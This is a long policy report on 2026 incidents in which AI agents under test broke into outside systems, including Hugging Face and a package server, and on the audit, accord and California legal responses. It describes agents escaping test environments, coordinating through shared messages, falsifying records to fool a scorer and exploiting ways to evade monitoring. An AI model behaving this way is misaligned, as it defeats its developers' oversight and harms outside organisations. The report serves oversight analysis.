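ComplexDiscovery reports that an outside contractor, Irregular, ran the environment that failed in Anthropic's case, as well as those in a similar case at Meta and a further one at OpenAI. Irregular is a Tel Aviv security-testing company that employs three of the people behind *AI Security Priorities*. On 29 July, it told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had attacked a real website, because the invented name of a test target happened to match a real domain and the environment was online by mistake. CyberScoop quotes Irregular as saying it had "unintentionally" made internet access available.

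Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported on 7 August that models from all three companies had compromised outside organisations while testing with Irregular. Much of this resulted from one contractor's configuration, so it should not be counted as three independent findings about three laboratories. But the developers chose the contractor, and none seems to have checked effectively that the environment was closed. An auditor who inspected only the developers' own buildings would have missed the problem, and finding it would have required access to a company in another country.

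Other outside testers have begun to check their own evaluations. METR (2026) said at the end of August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations. Bringing in an outside assessor also gives attackers another organisation to target. METR disclosed that outsiders had tried twice earlier in the year to get into its systems, and that in one attempt they stole a key for using public models.

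Google's case became public in September, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Gemini had hacked three companies. An OpenAI agent also reportedly gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. That case raises the cross-border problem most directly, because Australian officials can study the portal's logs but depend on an American company to learn what the agent was doing there and whether others like it were still running.

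### How long it took

The table covers cases with a clear starting date and counts the days from the start of each event. For Anthropic, it shows only the earliest incident and gives a range because the company dates that incident to April without specifying the day. The other Anthropic dates come from Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.

| Event | Began | Who noticed, and when | Outsider told | Made public | Days until told | Days until public |
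|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents leave each other messages during training | 12 May | An OpenAI team, late May | No outside victim | 5 August, in a conference talk | Not applicable | 85 |
| Agents gain administrator rights on OpenAI's package server | 26 June | OpenAI, 27 June and 5 July | The server software's maker, 6 July | By 5 August | 10 | Up to 40 |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI, 19–20 July | Hugging Face, 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | 9 | 5 and 10 |
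| Anthropic's models enter outside systems (earliest case) | April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Affected organisations, 27 July | 30 July | 88–117 | 91–120 |

The companies disclosed the incidents fairly quickly once they understood that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and published a day later. Anthropic took three days to contact the organisations and six to publish. Most of the delay came before the companies knew what had happened. A law that counts the reporting deadline from when a company discovers an incident would therefore have shortened these delays very little, and it would reward companies for not looking for incidents.

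The events of May are the exception. Somebody at OpenAI knew about the message board and the internet access more than six weeks before the breach, but didn't pass this on in a way that got others to act. A reporting rule would have to specify whether a company "knows" something when only one team has seen it.

### Bad engineering or models that outgrew their tests

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, regards the incidents as ordinary engineering lapses. This seems right for the tests at Irregular, where somebody left an environment connected to the internet and models instructed to hack a target hacked one. That explains what happened without reference to the models' skill or any unusual persistence.

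OpenAI also made many ordinary mistakes. All the agents shared one set of credentials for the package server. Staff saw the warning signs but let the tests continue, and later restarted them after fixing only the security holes they had found. OpenAI had also turned off the filters it uses in its public products, which Wijk and colleagues think would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

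But lapses explain only part of what happened at OpenAI. The agents found weaknesses that neither OpenAI nor the server's maker knew about. After a professional security team spent two days repairing the server, the agents got back online within about a day of the restart. They also shared their discoveries, so what worked for one agent became available to hundreds of others. A shared package server is common and sensible for software that cannot attack it, but these models used it to get out.

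The two readings are compatible, and the Hugging Face breach probably required both a mistake and a capable model. Most complicated systems contain some mistakes. As models improve, they can exploit mistakes that used to be harmless, so a laboratory with the same error rate as last year will have more breaches.

They do lead to different audits. If the lapses are the whole problem, an auditor can check whether the environment can reach the internet, whether agents share credentials, who gets the alerts and whether on-call staff can stop a run. A competent security firm could do this now. Such an audit would have caught the errors at Irregular, and clear rules on when to stop a run might well have changed the response to the alert of 27 June, which staff investigated before letting the test continue.

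If models are becoming too capable for their environments to contain, passing that list is not enough. The auditor also needs to have a capable model try to escape, and to repeat the test with each stronger model, because last year's result is weak evidence about this year's. Some escapes will still succeed, so detection matters as much as containment. The auditor would want to check how long the laboratory takes to notice a staged escape, and whether it keeps logs where the agents cannot change them. Judging by the events of July, OpenAI would have done badly on both.

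### Why the known cases are mostly American

Nearly all the public cases involve American developers. One explanation is that these companies have the most capable models and test them hardest. Another is that they have disclosed more, and the way these incidents came to light suggests that this explains much of the pattern. Hugging Face caught its intruder but could not tell whose it was. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing. If a company in any country had caused these intrusions and kept quiet, the Hugging Face hack would still be unsolved and the other two would be unknown.

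There have also been American incidents beyond the famous ones. California's suit against OpenAI cites 80, and The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens across the major AI companies before it called for systematic logging and independent investigation of the worst. The UK's AI Security Institute has also disclosed unsanctioned actions in its own tests. The absence of similar reports from Chinese or European developers is therefore very weak evidence that their containment is better. Anthropic also had no incidents to report before it started looking for them on 23 July.

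## Outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to his company and called on every frontier developer to do the same. According to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, the evaluators would check that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and assess whether its models are aligned with its intentions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day. By late November, OpenAI had signed four agreements that give outsiders much less access than an employee has, and Anthropic had hired a company that does a lot of other business with it.

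### What outsiders saw before the pledges

Most outside assessors used to test a nearly finished model through an online interface, much as a customer would use it, and had little time to do so. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists two weeks for METR's work on one OpenAI model in November 2025 and eight days for a biosecurity group's work on GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Such tests can show that a model is good at hacking, but they don't let the tester see the environment meant to contain it.

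The client often controlled publication too. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. METR disclosed this at the top of the report.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper by Charnock, Williams and colleagues, dates the first embedded assessment at a frontier developer to March 2026. In that assessment, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

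METR and Redwood Research ran a similar pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, alongside their better-known investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Each sent one researcher. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They found a trick agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and a potential way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions.

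These findings directly concern containment, so the pilot is more relevant here than most tests of models. But outsiders have little evidence to assess, because the public received only a broad summary, while OpenAI received a 61-page report. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

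### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its four layers of control:

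1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports from the teams running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

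The first layer is a firmer promise of containment than anything in the Seoul commitments. None of the layers deals with the theft of model weights.

The second layer resembles internal audit at large companies, where employees check their colleagues' controls and report to the board. Internal auditors can read staff messages and unreleased code without raising fears that secrets will leave the company. They can also keep checking after outside assessors leave. However, they depend on the company for their pay and careers. The accord's wording also lets the team that checks the controls get them repaired, so it could end up judging its own repairs. An outside auditor can partly correct for this by repeating a sample of the internal team's tests.

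The third layer gives the company wide discretion. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, and the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. The four layers also don't specify how much access the auditor must get or require the company to publish the report. A company could hire a lenient auditor, show it very little, keep the report for its board, and still reasonably claim to have complied. The signatories accept that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later.

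### Anthropic hires a business partner

On 18 September, Anthropic announced the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded assessor. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists tasks that include red-teaming models (trying to make them misbehave), assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards.

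Anthropic describes a broader role for embedded assessors, expecting them to watch models in training, follow decisions about them, speak directly to employees and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Those checks could cover security, because Anthropic has committed to keeping or improving its existing protections for model weights. But Accenture's listed tasks don't include security, and Anthropic says many details are still open.

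Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic acknowledges the problem with direct payment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes it as saying that funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

Accenture's other business with Anthropic may matter more than the fee. In December 2025, the two companies formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture makes money by helping other companies adopt Claude, so a report that Anthropic's containment is poor could cost Accenture sales.

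On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded assessors independent. They wrote that a frontier company should not own or govern its assessors, that payment should not depend on the findings, and that assessors should have no other significant commercial business with the company. Accenture's fee could meet the condition on payment, but its joint business group with Anthropic almost certainly violates the condition on other business. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) describes a similar partnership with OpenAI, so Accenture would have the same difficulty there.

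Anthropic answers that the work is too urgent to wait for a better funding system, and that it will bring in other assessors. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that the Accenture deal is not exclusive, and that Anthropic was also discussing pilots that METR and others would fund themselves. This is a good answer if the other assessors may examine the same things as Accenture, but a poor one if the commercial partner gets employee-like access while the non-profits get small pilots.

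The Straits Times reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, doubts METR's independence because of its links to people who work at or invest in Anthropic. METR says that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it, though it has accepted free use of their models for its research. Such ties will be hard to avoid while few people are qualified to do the work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry. They also want standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a favourable auditor.

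### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models for safety problems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the most detailed account of the terms and quotes OpenAI's post and the assessors' statements at length.

Apollo's agreement is the most ambitious. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims about "subversion", meaning a model's covert work against its developer's intentions:

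- Training gave the models no incentive for it.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
- The models have not attempted it when OpenAI staff used them internally.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

If all six work full time, Apollo will spend more than thirty times as many working weeks at OpenAI as METR spent at Anthropic in March.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will spend six weeks examining how good OpenAI's alignment tests are, and the two organisations plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. Goodfire, which specialises in studying what happens inside a model, will help monitor and debug training.

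In the table, "not stated" means that neither thezvi nor ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names a payer. OpenAI or the assessor may have named one elsewhere.

| Assessor and client | Remit | Access | Payer | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Testing models and safeguards; assessing alignment | Comparable to an employee's, according to Anthropic | Anthropic | No settled rules in September |
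| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, code, training data and logs; staff approved by OpenAI | Not stated | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential material, but not simply because it is unfavourable |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run; a second review, of monitoring, not yet agreed | Saved versions of the model, and training, test and monitoring records from that run | Not stated; METR says it takes no funding from AI companies | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
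| Transluce, at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents; researchers approved by OpenAI | Not stated | Findings, except results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs; alignment | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not stated | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

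None of the five published remits covers security. No assessor is assigned to find out who can copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's model weights, or whether an intruder could.

Two of the assessors, Apollo and METR, may look at part of containment. Apollo will examine whether models have tried to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use and whether OpenAI would detect such attempts. METR's first review is about model behaviour, though it could reveal an escape that OpenAI's monitors missed. Its second review would test monitoring more directly, if the two sides agree on its scope. The remits of Transluce, Goodfire and Accenture cover only how models behave and the tests and safeguards applied to them.

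All of this work could succeed without anybody examining a server like the one OpenAI's agents used to reach the internet in July. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, many researchers, including Apollo's, believe that permanent outside observers could have prevented the Hugging Face breach. This is possible, but OpenAI's own staff saw warning signs in May and June and let the tests continue. An outsider would have needed to look at the infrastructure, recognise the danger and reach somebody willing to stop the run.

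Goodfire's role also differs in kind from an audit. If it helps to fix a training run and then reports on how well the run went, it is partly reviewing its own work. thezvi thinks the arrangement closely resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. This is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence.

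### Approved interviewees and no Slack

Many safety researchers said these terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

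Apollo may suggest which staff to speak to, but OpenAI must approve them. If another employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. An engineer who wanted to tell Apollo that colleagues had ignored an alarm therefore could not do so without OpenAI knowing. Access to internal messages matters for a similar reason, because an assessor who could read them in May would have had a fair chance of noticing that the warning was not reaching the right people.

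Apollo also faces a restriction on how it may use what it hears. Suppose an approved engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo may publish this if it can confirm it independently, for example from logs. Otherwise it must ask OpenAI for a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it may not publish what the engineer said.

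OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, and all three criticised the agreements. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly walk back. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors still negotiating over small improvements in access. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the dismissals was inappropriate sharing of information in outside safety work. Whether or not that charge is fair, employees who know about it may be more careful around assessors.

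Some of the critics have their own disputes with OpenAI. The dismissed researchers have an obvious grievance, and *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), which attacks the programme, appeared in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing the company. But their main points don't depend on their testimony, because Apollo published its own restrictions and OpenAI admits in a footnote to its post that METR's scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

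OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also says the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord. That is plausible, since the accord doesn't specify how much access assessors should get, but Altman said their access should be "employee-like".

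AI companies also worry that assessors could pass secrets to competitors. This concern is real, since METR has worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it justifies escorts, company-owned devices and redaction of technical details. It is a much weaker reason for the company to choose who is interviewed, because an assessor under a duty of confidentiality is no more likely to leak a secret if it came from an engineer the company didn't choose.

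The publication terms have improved, however. In June, METR's whole report needed OpenAI's approval. Under the November agreement, OpenAI can't remove a finding from Apollo's reports just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Readers will be much better able to judge how far to trust the results.

### Where the arrangements stand on the assurance scale

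Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can support rather than how safe the company is. A company could therefore do badly in an audit at the highest level.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Conclusions mainly about a particular system |
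| AAL-2 | Gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers the company as a whole | Broader conclusions about company-level risks, still partly on trust |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines more of the company's systems and processes | Greater confidence, but without ruling out serious deception |
| AAL-4 | Covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with checks that can withstand deception | Confidence that the company has not misled the auditor on anything important |

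A company might claim that its agents cannot reach the internet during tests. At AAL-1, an auditor might check this in one environment the company had set up for the purpose. At AAL-2, the auditor might also get a list of all such environments, look at their configuration and incident records, and ask who can approve exceptions. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that the list was complete and that nobody had altered the records. That was not yet feasible in January, and the falsified outputs in the Hugging Face case show part of the reason.

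OpenAI's November agreements fit best between AAL-1 and AAL-2. The assessors will see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, which is more than an outside tester normally gets. But AAL-2 requires a view of the whole company, and each assessor examines a narrow question using material that OpenAI has largely selected. Even together, the four assessments don't cover the whole company, because they all concentrate on alignment. Brundage and colleagues want frontier audits to cover information security, misuse, unintended model behaviour and wider social harm.

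The summer pilot by METR and Redwood belongs in the same category. The assessors had deep access, but they covered only one monitoring system over three weeks.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture could reach AAL-2 if the assessors can follow decisions across the company and speak to anyone they choose. The published details are too limited to assign it a level yet. Accenture's commercial interest in Claude would also count against it, since Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to be free of commercial influence at every assurance level.

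### Access, independence and confidentiality by design

Charnock and colleagues propose giving assessors the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. The company would also give assessors any other information they asked for unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to tell them. OpenAI's agreement instead lists what an assessor may see, and the assessor has to negotiate for anything else.

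They address the worry about secrets mostly with physical controls. Assessors who work on site can look at sensitive material without taking it away, so embedding them can be safer than sending data to their office. A company can supervise the visitors, keep them away from unrelated work, vet them and make them wait before they join a competitor. METR and Redwood worked under such controls at OpenAI, with escorts and company devices that never left the premises, and still found vulnerabilities. Brundage and colleagues add that a company could show its most sensitive information to only part of the audit team, or let an AI system summarise it. Human access seems safer than AI summaries for now, given how often the model that read the Hugging Face evidence made mistakes.

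To keep assessors independent, Charnock and colleagues want them to have editorial control and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and the assessor would say whether the redactions affected the conclusions. Apollo's terms are close to these, except for the rule on employees' statements.

They also want assessment to be continuous, with extra investigations after serious incidents. They would call Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks an interim approach. If a company doesn't fix a serious problem that an assessor finds, the assessor should report it to the board or a similar body and, as the practice matures, to a government. Without a way to escalate, an embedded assessor who had seen the message board in May might have had no more success than OpenAI's own staff.

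At a minimum, the assessors would examine the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents and the alignment of models. This would cover containment properly, including attempts to bypass the restrictions. Charnock and colleagues mention the protection of model weights only as a possible extension, because they consider the risks from a company's own use of AI urgent and hard to examine from outside. That is a fair reason, but a government worried about theft would need to ask for more.

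### What a foreign government could do with the reports

Anthropic and OpenAI, which host these assessors, are both American, as are xAI and Microsoft, whose chief executives have expressed general support for the idea. The accord's only link to Britain is Google's ownership of Google DeepMind. No Chinese or European developer has a well-known equivalent, though one could have let outsiders in without publicity. The European Union's code of practice calls for independent external evaluators to test models, a narrower task than examining a company from within.

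A foreign government could already make some use of the American reports. It can give considerable weight to the problems they disclose. When METR and Redwood report a way to evade OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI agrees that it had something to fix, none of the three has an obvious reason to invent the problem. A technical agency in London or Beijing could then ask its own developers whether they have the same weakness.

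A favorable finding is harder for a foreign official to use than an unfavorable one. If Apollo finds no attempted subversion, the official will want to know which models and periods it examined, which staff it could not meet and what OpenAI withheld. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because sharing it is technically infeasible. It helps that Apollo can disclose these limits, but the official can't inspect the missing material. None of the assessors is assigned to examine the security of model weights, so the official would have no finding from them on that.

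Foreign governments would also have to trust the assessor. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body whose standards would need government approval and which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. An allied government could then rely on more than the assessor's reputation. This would help China less, because it would have to trust an American company, the assessor that company chose and a supervisor that answered to the American government.

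## State laws in the United States and California's suit against OpenAI

An outside assessor at OpenAI or Anthropic sees what the company agrees to show, whereas a state government can pass laws, demand documents and sue. California has the most reach, because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Its main law on frontier AI, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26*. SB 53 was therefore in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but when California sued OpenAI over the breach in November, its reported claims rested on older and more general laws.

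### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Neither threshold depends on where a developer is based, so a Chinese or French company could meet both. However, California would struggle to enforce the law against a company with no business in the state.

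A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from outsiders and insiders, but the law sets no minimum level of protection. A company could describe defences that would stop only opportunistic hackers (SL2 on RAND's scale) and comply by maintaining them. It may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law still goes further than the Seoul commitments, because a company now breaks the law if it ignores its current framework.

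The requirement closest to a containment rule is that the framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Large developers also send confidential summaries of these risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

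Developers must report "critical safety incidents", but the definition is so narrow that a company might not have to report the theft of its best model. Unauthorised copying of weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The last category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

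The Hugging Face breach does not fit this definition well. The agents took code, not weights, and nobody has reported any injuries. The agents did falsify some records, but OpenAI could argue that they were trying to fool an automated scorer, not its staff. California Governor Gavin Newsom's September order asked for advice on adding loss-of-control incidents to the definition, and TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* gives the Hugging Face attack as an example.

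A developer must report an incident within 15 days of "discovering" it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 15-day limit would not have sped up the July disclosures. But if the law had covered the message board and internet access that an OpenAI team noticed around 26 May, a report would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the breach. However, the law does not define "discovering", so OpenAI might have argued that one team's knowledge did not count as the company's.

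### Protection for employees who speak up

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or that the company has broken SB 53. The company may not forbid this by contract or punish them for it.

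If a dismissed engineer shows that the disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

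These rules could have helped a member of OpenAI's safety staff who was worried about the message board in May. They would have done less for a researcher with no responsibility for risk, although California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. SB 53 does not list outside assessors as recipients, so an OpenAI engineer has a clearer right to tell the attorney general about a disabled monitor than to tell Apollo Research, which would have to involve OpenAI first.

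### Trust without much verification

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts whom Newsom had convened, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, which SB 53 followed. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Bateman, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own protections and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The law should also produce evidence for later laws, because acting too early may entrench a bad policy and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

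As written, SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives the summaries on internal use, and the attorney general can sue, but SB 53 gives neither the power to enter a laboratory, test an environment or order an audit. A company must describe its approach to using outside evaluators and disclose how far they were involved in assessing a new model, but it could arguably comply by saying that it used none. In their analysis of the bill, California State Assembly staff called it a "very light-touch approach."

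The penalty is also light, at most $1 million per violation. A company just above the revenue threshold takes in that much in less than 18 hours. When a company redacts a published document, it must keep the full version for five years, which would help a later investigator. SB 53 does not similarly require companies to keep test logs, although logs and transcripts were the best evidence about what happened in July.

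Singer and colleagues accept that the law is only a first step. They want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to make sure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. The report discloses that some of them have changed jobs since doing the work. One writer is now at Anthropic, another is at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI. The recommendations would put these companies under more oversight than they now face, so the report does not seem to favour them.

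SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315), according to Singer and colleagues. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's.

### Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that regulate the people who audit AI. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said that industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither law requires an AI company to hire an auditor, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, although the CBS headline suggests otherwise.

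Bauer-Kahan's law, AB 1405, creates a compulsory register for anyone who audits a company's controls for compliance with state law. Auditors may not take a job if a financial or business interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. They must describe the audit's limitations in their reports and keep the records for at least ten years.

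Some of the current embedded assessors would probably have difficulty meeting these rules. Accenture sells services built on Anthropic's Claude, and Goodfire helps OpenAI debug the training that Goodfire studies. But AB 1405 covers only audits of controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law. It would presumably cover a check on whether Anthropic follows its published framework, because SB 53 makes the framework binding, but it might not cover a study of whether a model is aligned.

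The other law, SB 813, lets auditors apply for a higher, voluntary status as an "independent verification organisation". If somebody sues an AI company over harm from a model, the fact that the company was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat it as a mitigating factor. That could encourage companies to hire these auditors, but also to look for one who finds nothing.

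SB 813 also directs the state to avoid duplicate work by accepting earlier audits against similar requirements, after a check for gaps. A SOC 2 report could qualify, so the check would need to cover whether the report leaves out the company's research clusters.

OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed them. The Alliance argued that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The concern is reasonable, since a Californian designation is of little use to officials in Brussels or Beijing unless they know what it required.

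### Proposals to make audits compulsory

Newsom's September order also asked for advice on stronger laws. The resulting report, published in November, recommends much of what SB 53 lacks. Licensed verifiers would assess large developers throughout training and deployment and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

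The experts also suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies rather than letting companies choose their own. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes a METR employee, Rif Saurous, who told a state hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. This admission deserves weight because METR's own work inside OpenAI depends on OpenAI's consent.

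Other recommendations would cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Officials could also order the immediate shutdown of a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The developer could challenge the order in court, but it would apply in the meantime. This power would be useful only if officials learned of the danger in time. In early July, nobody outside OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a server, so officials would not have known to order a shutdown.

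None of this is law yet. According to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, Newsom said on 23 November that he had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

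| Measure | Who is covered | Main duty | Outside audit | Start date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents; send the state summaries on internal use | Not required | In force since 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| SB 813 | Auditors who want the higher status | Show expertise in AI risk; report every year | Voluntary | Criteria due by 1 May 2027 | Loss of the status |
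| AB 1405 | Anyone who audits compliance with state law | Register; meet rules on independence and reporting | Not required | Register due by 1 December 2027; compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Removal from the register; referral to the attorney general |
| November 2026 proposals | Large developers and their verifiers | Meet state standards; report critical incidents within 48 hours; show that models can be shut down | Required | None; they need legislation | Loss of licence for verifiers; emergency shutdown of models |

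### The suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. No court has yet tested his allegations. Reuters describes the case as the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents.

The state's two main legal arguments are that OpenAI broke California's consumer-protection law by misleading consumers about how safely it tests its models, and that its conduct is a public nuisance. A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or rights. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

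Much of the case depends on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the breach. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, the state alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The missed warnings in OpenAI's own technical report support the state's argument, but the agents also used previously unknown flaws. A judge might accept that OpenAI should have expected an escape but doubt that it should have expected an attack on another company.

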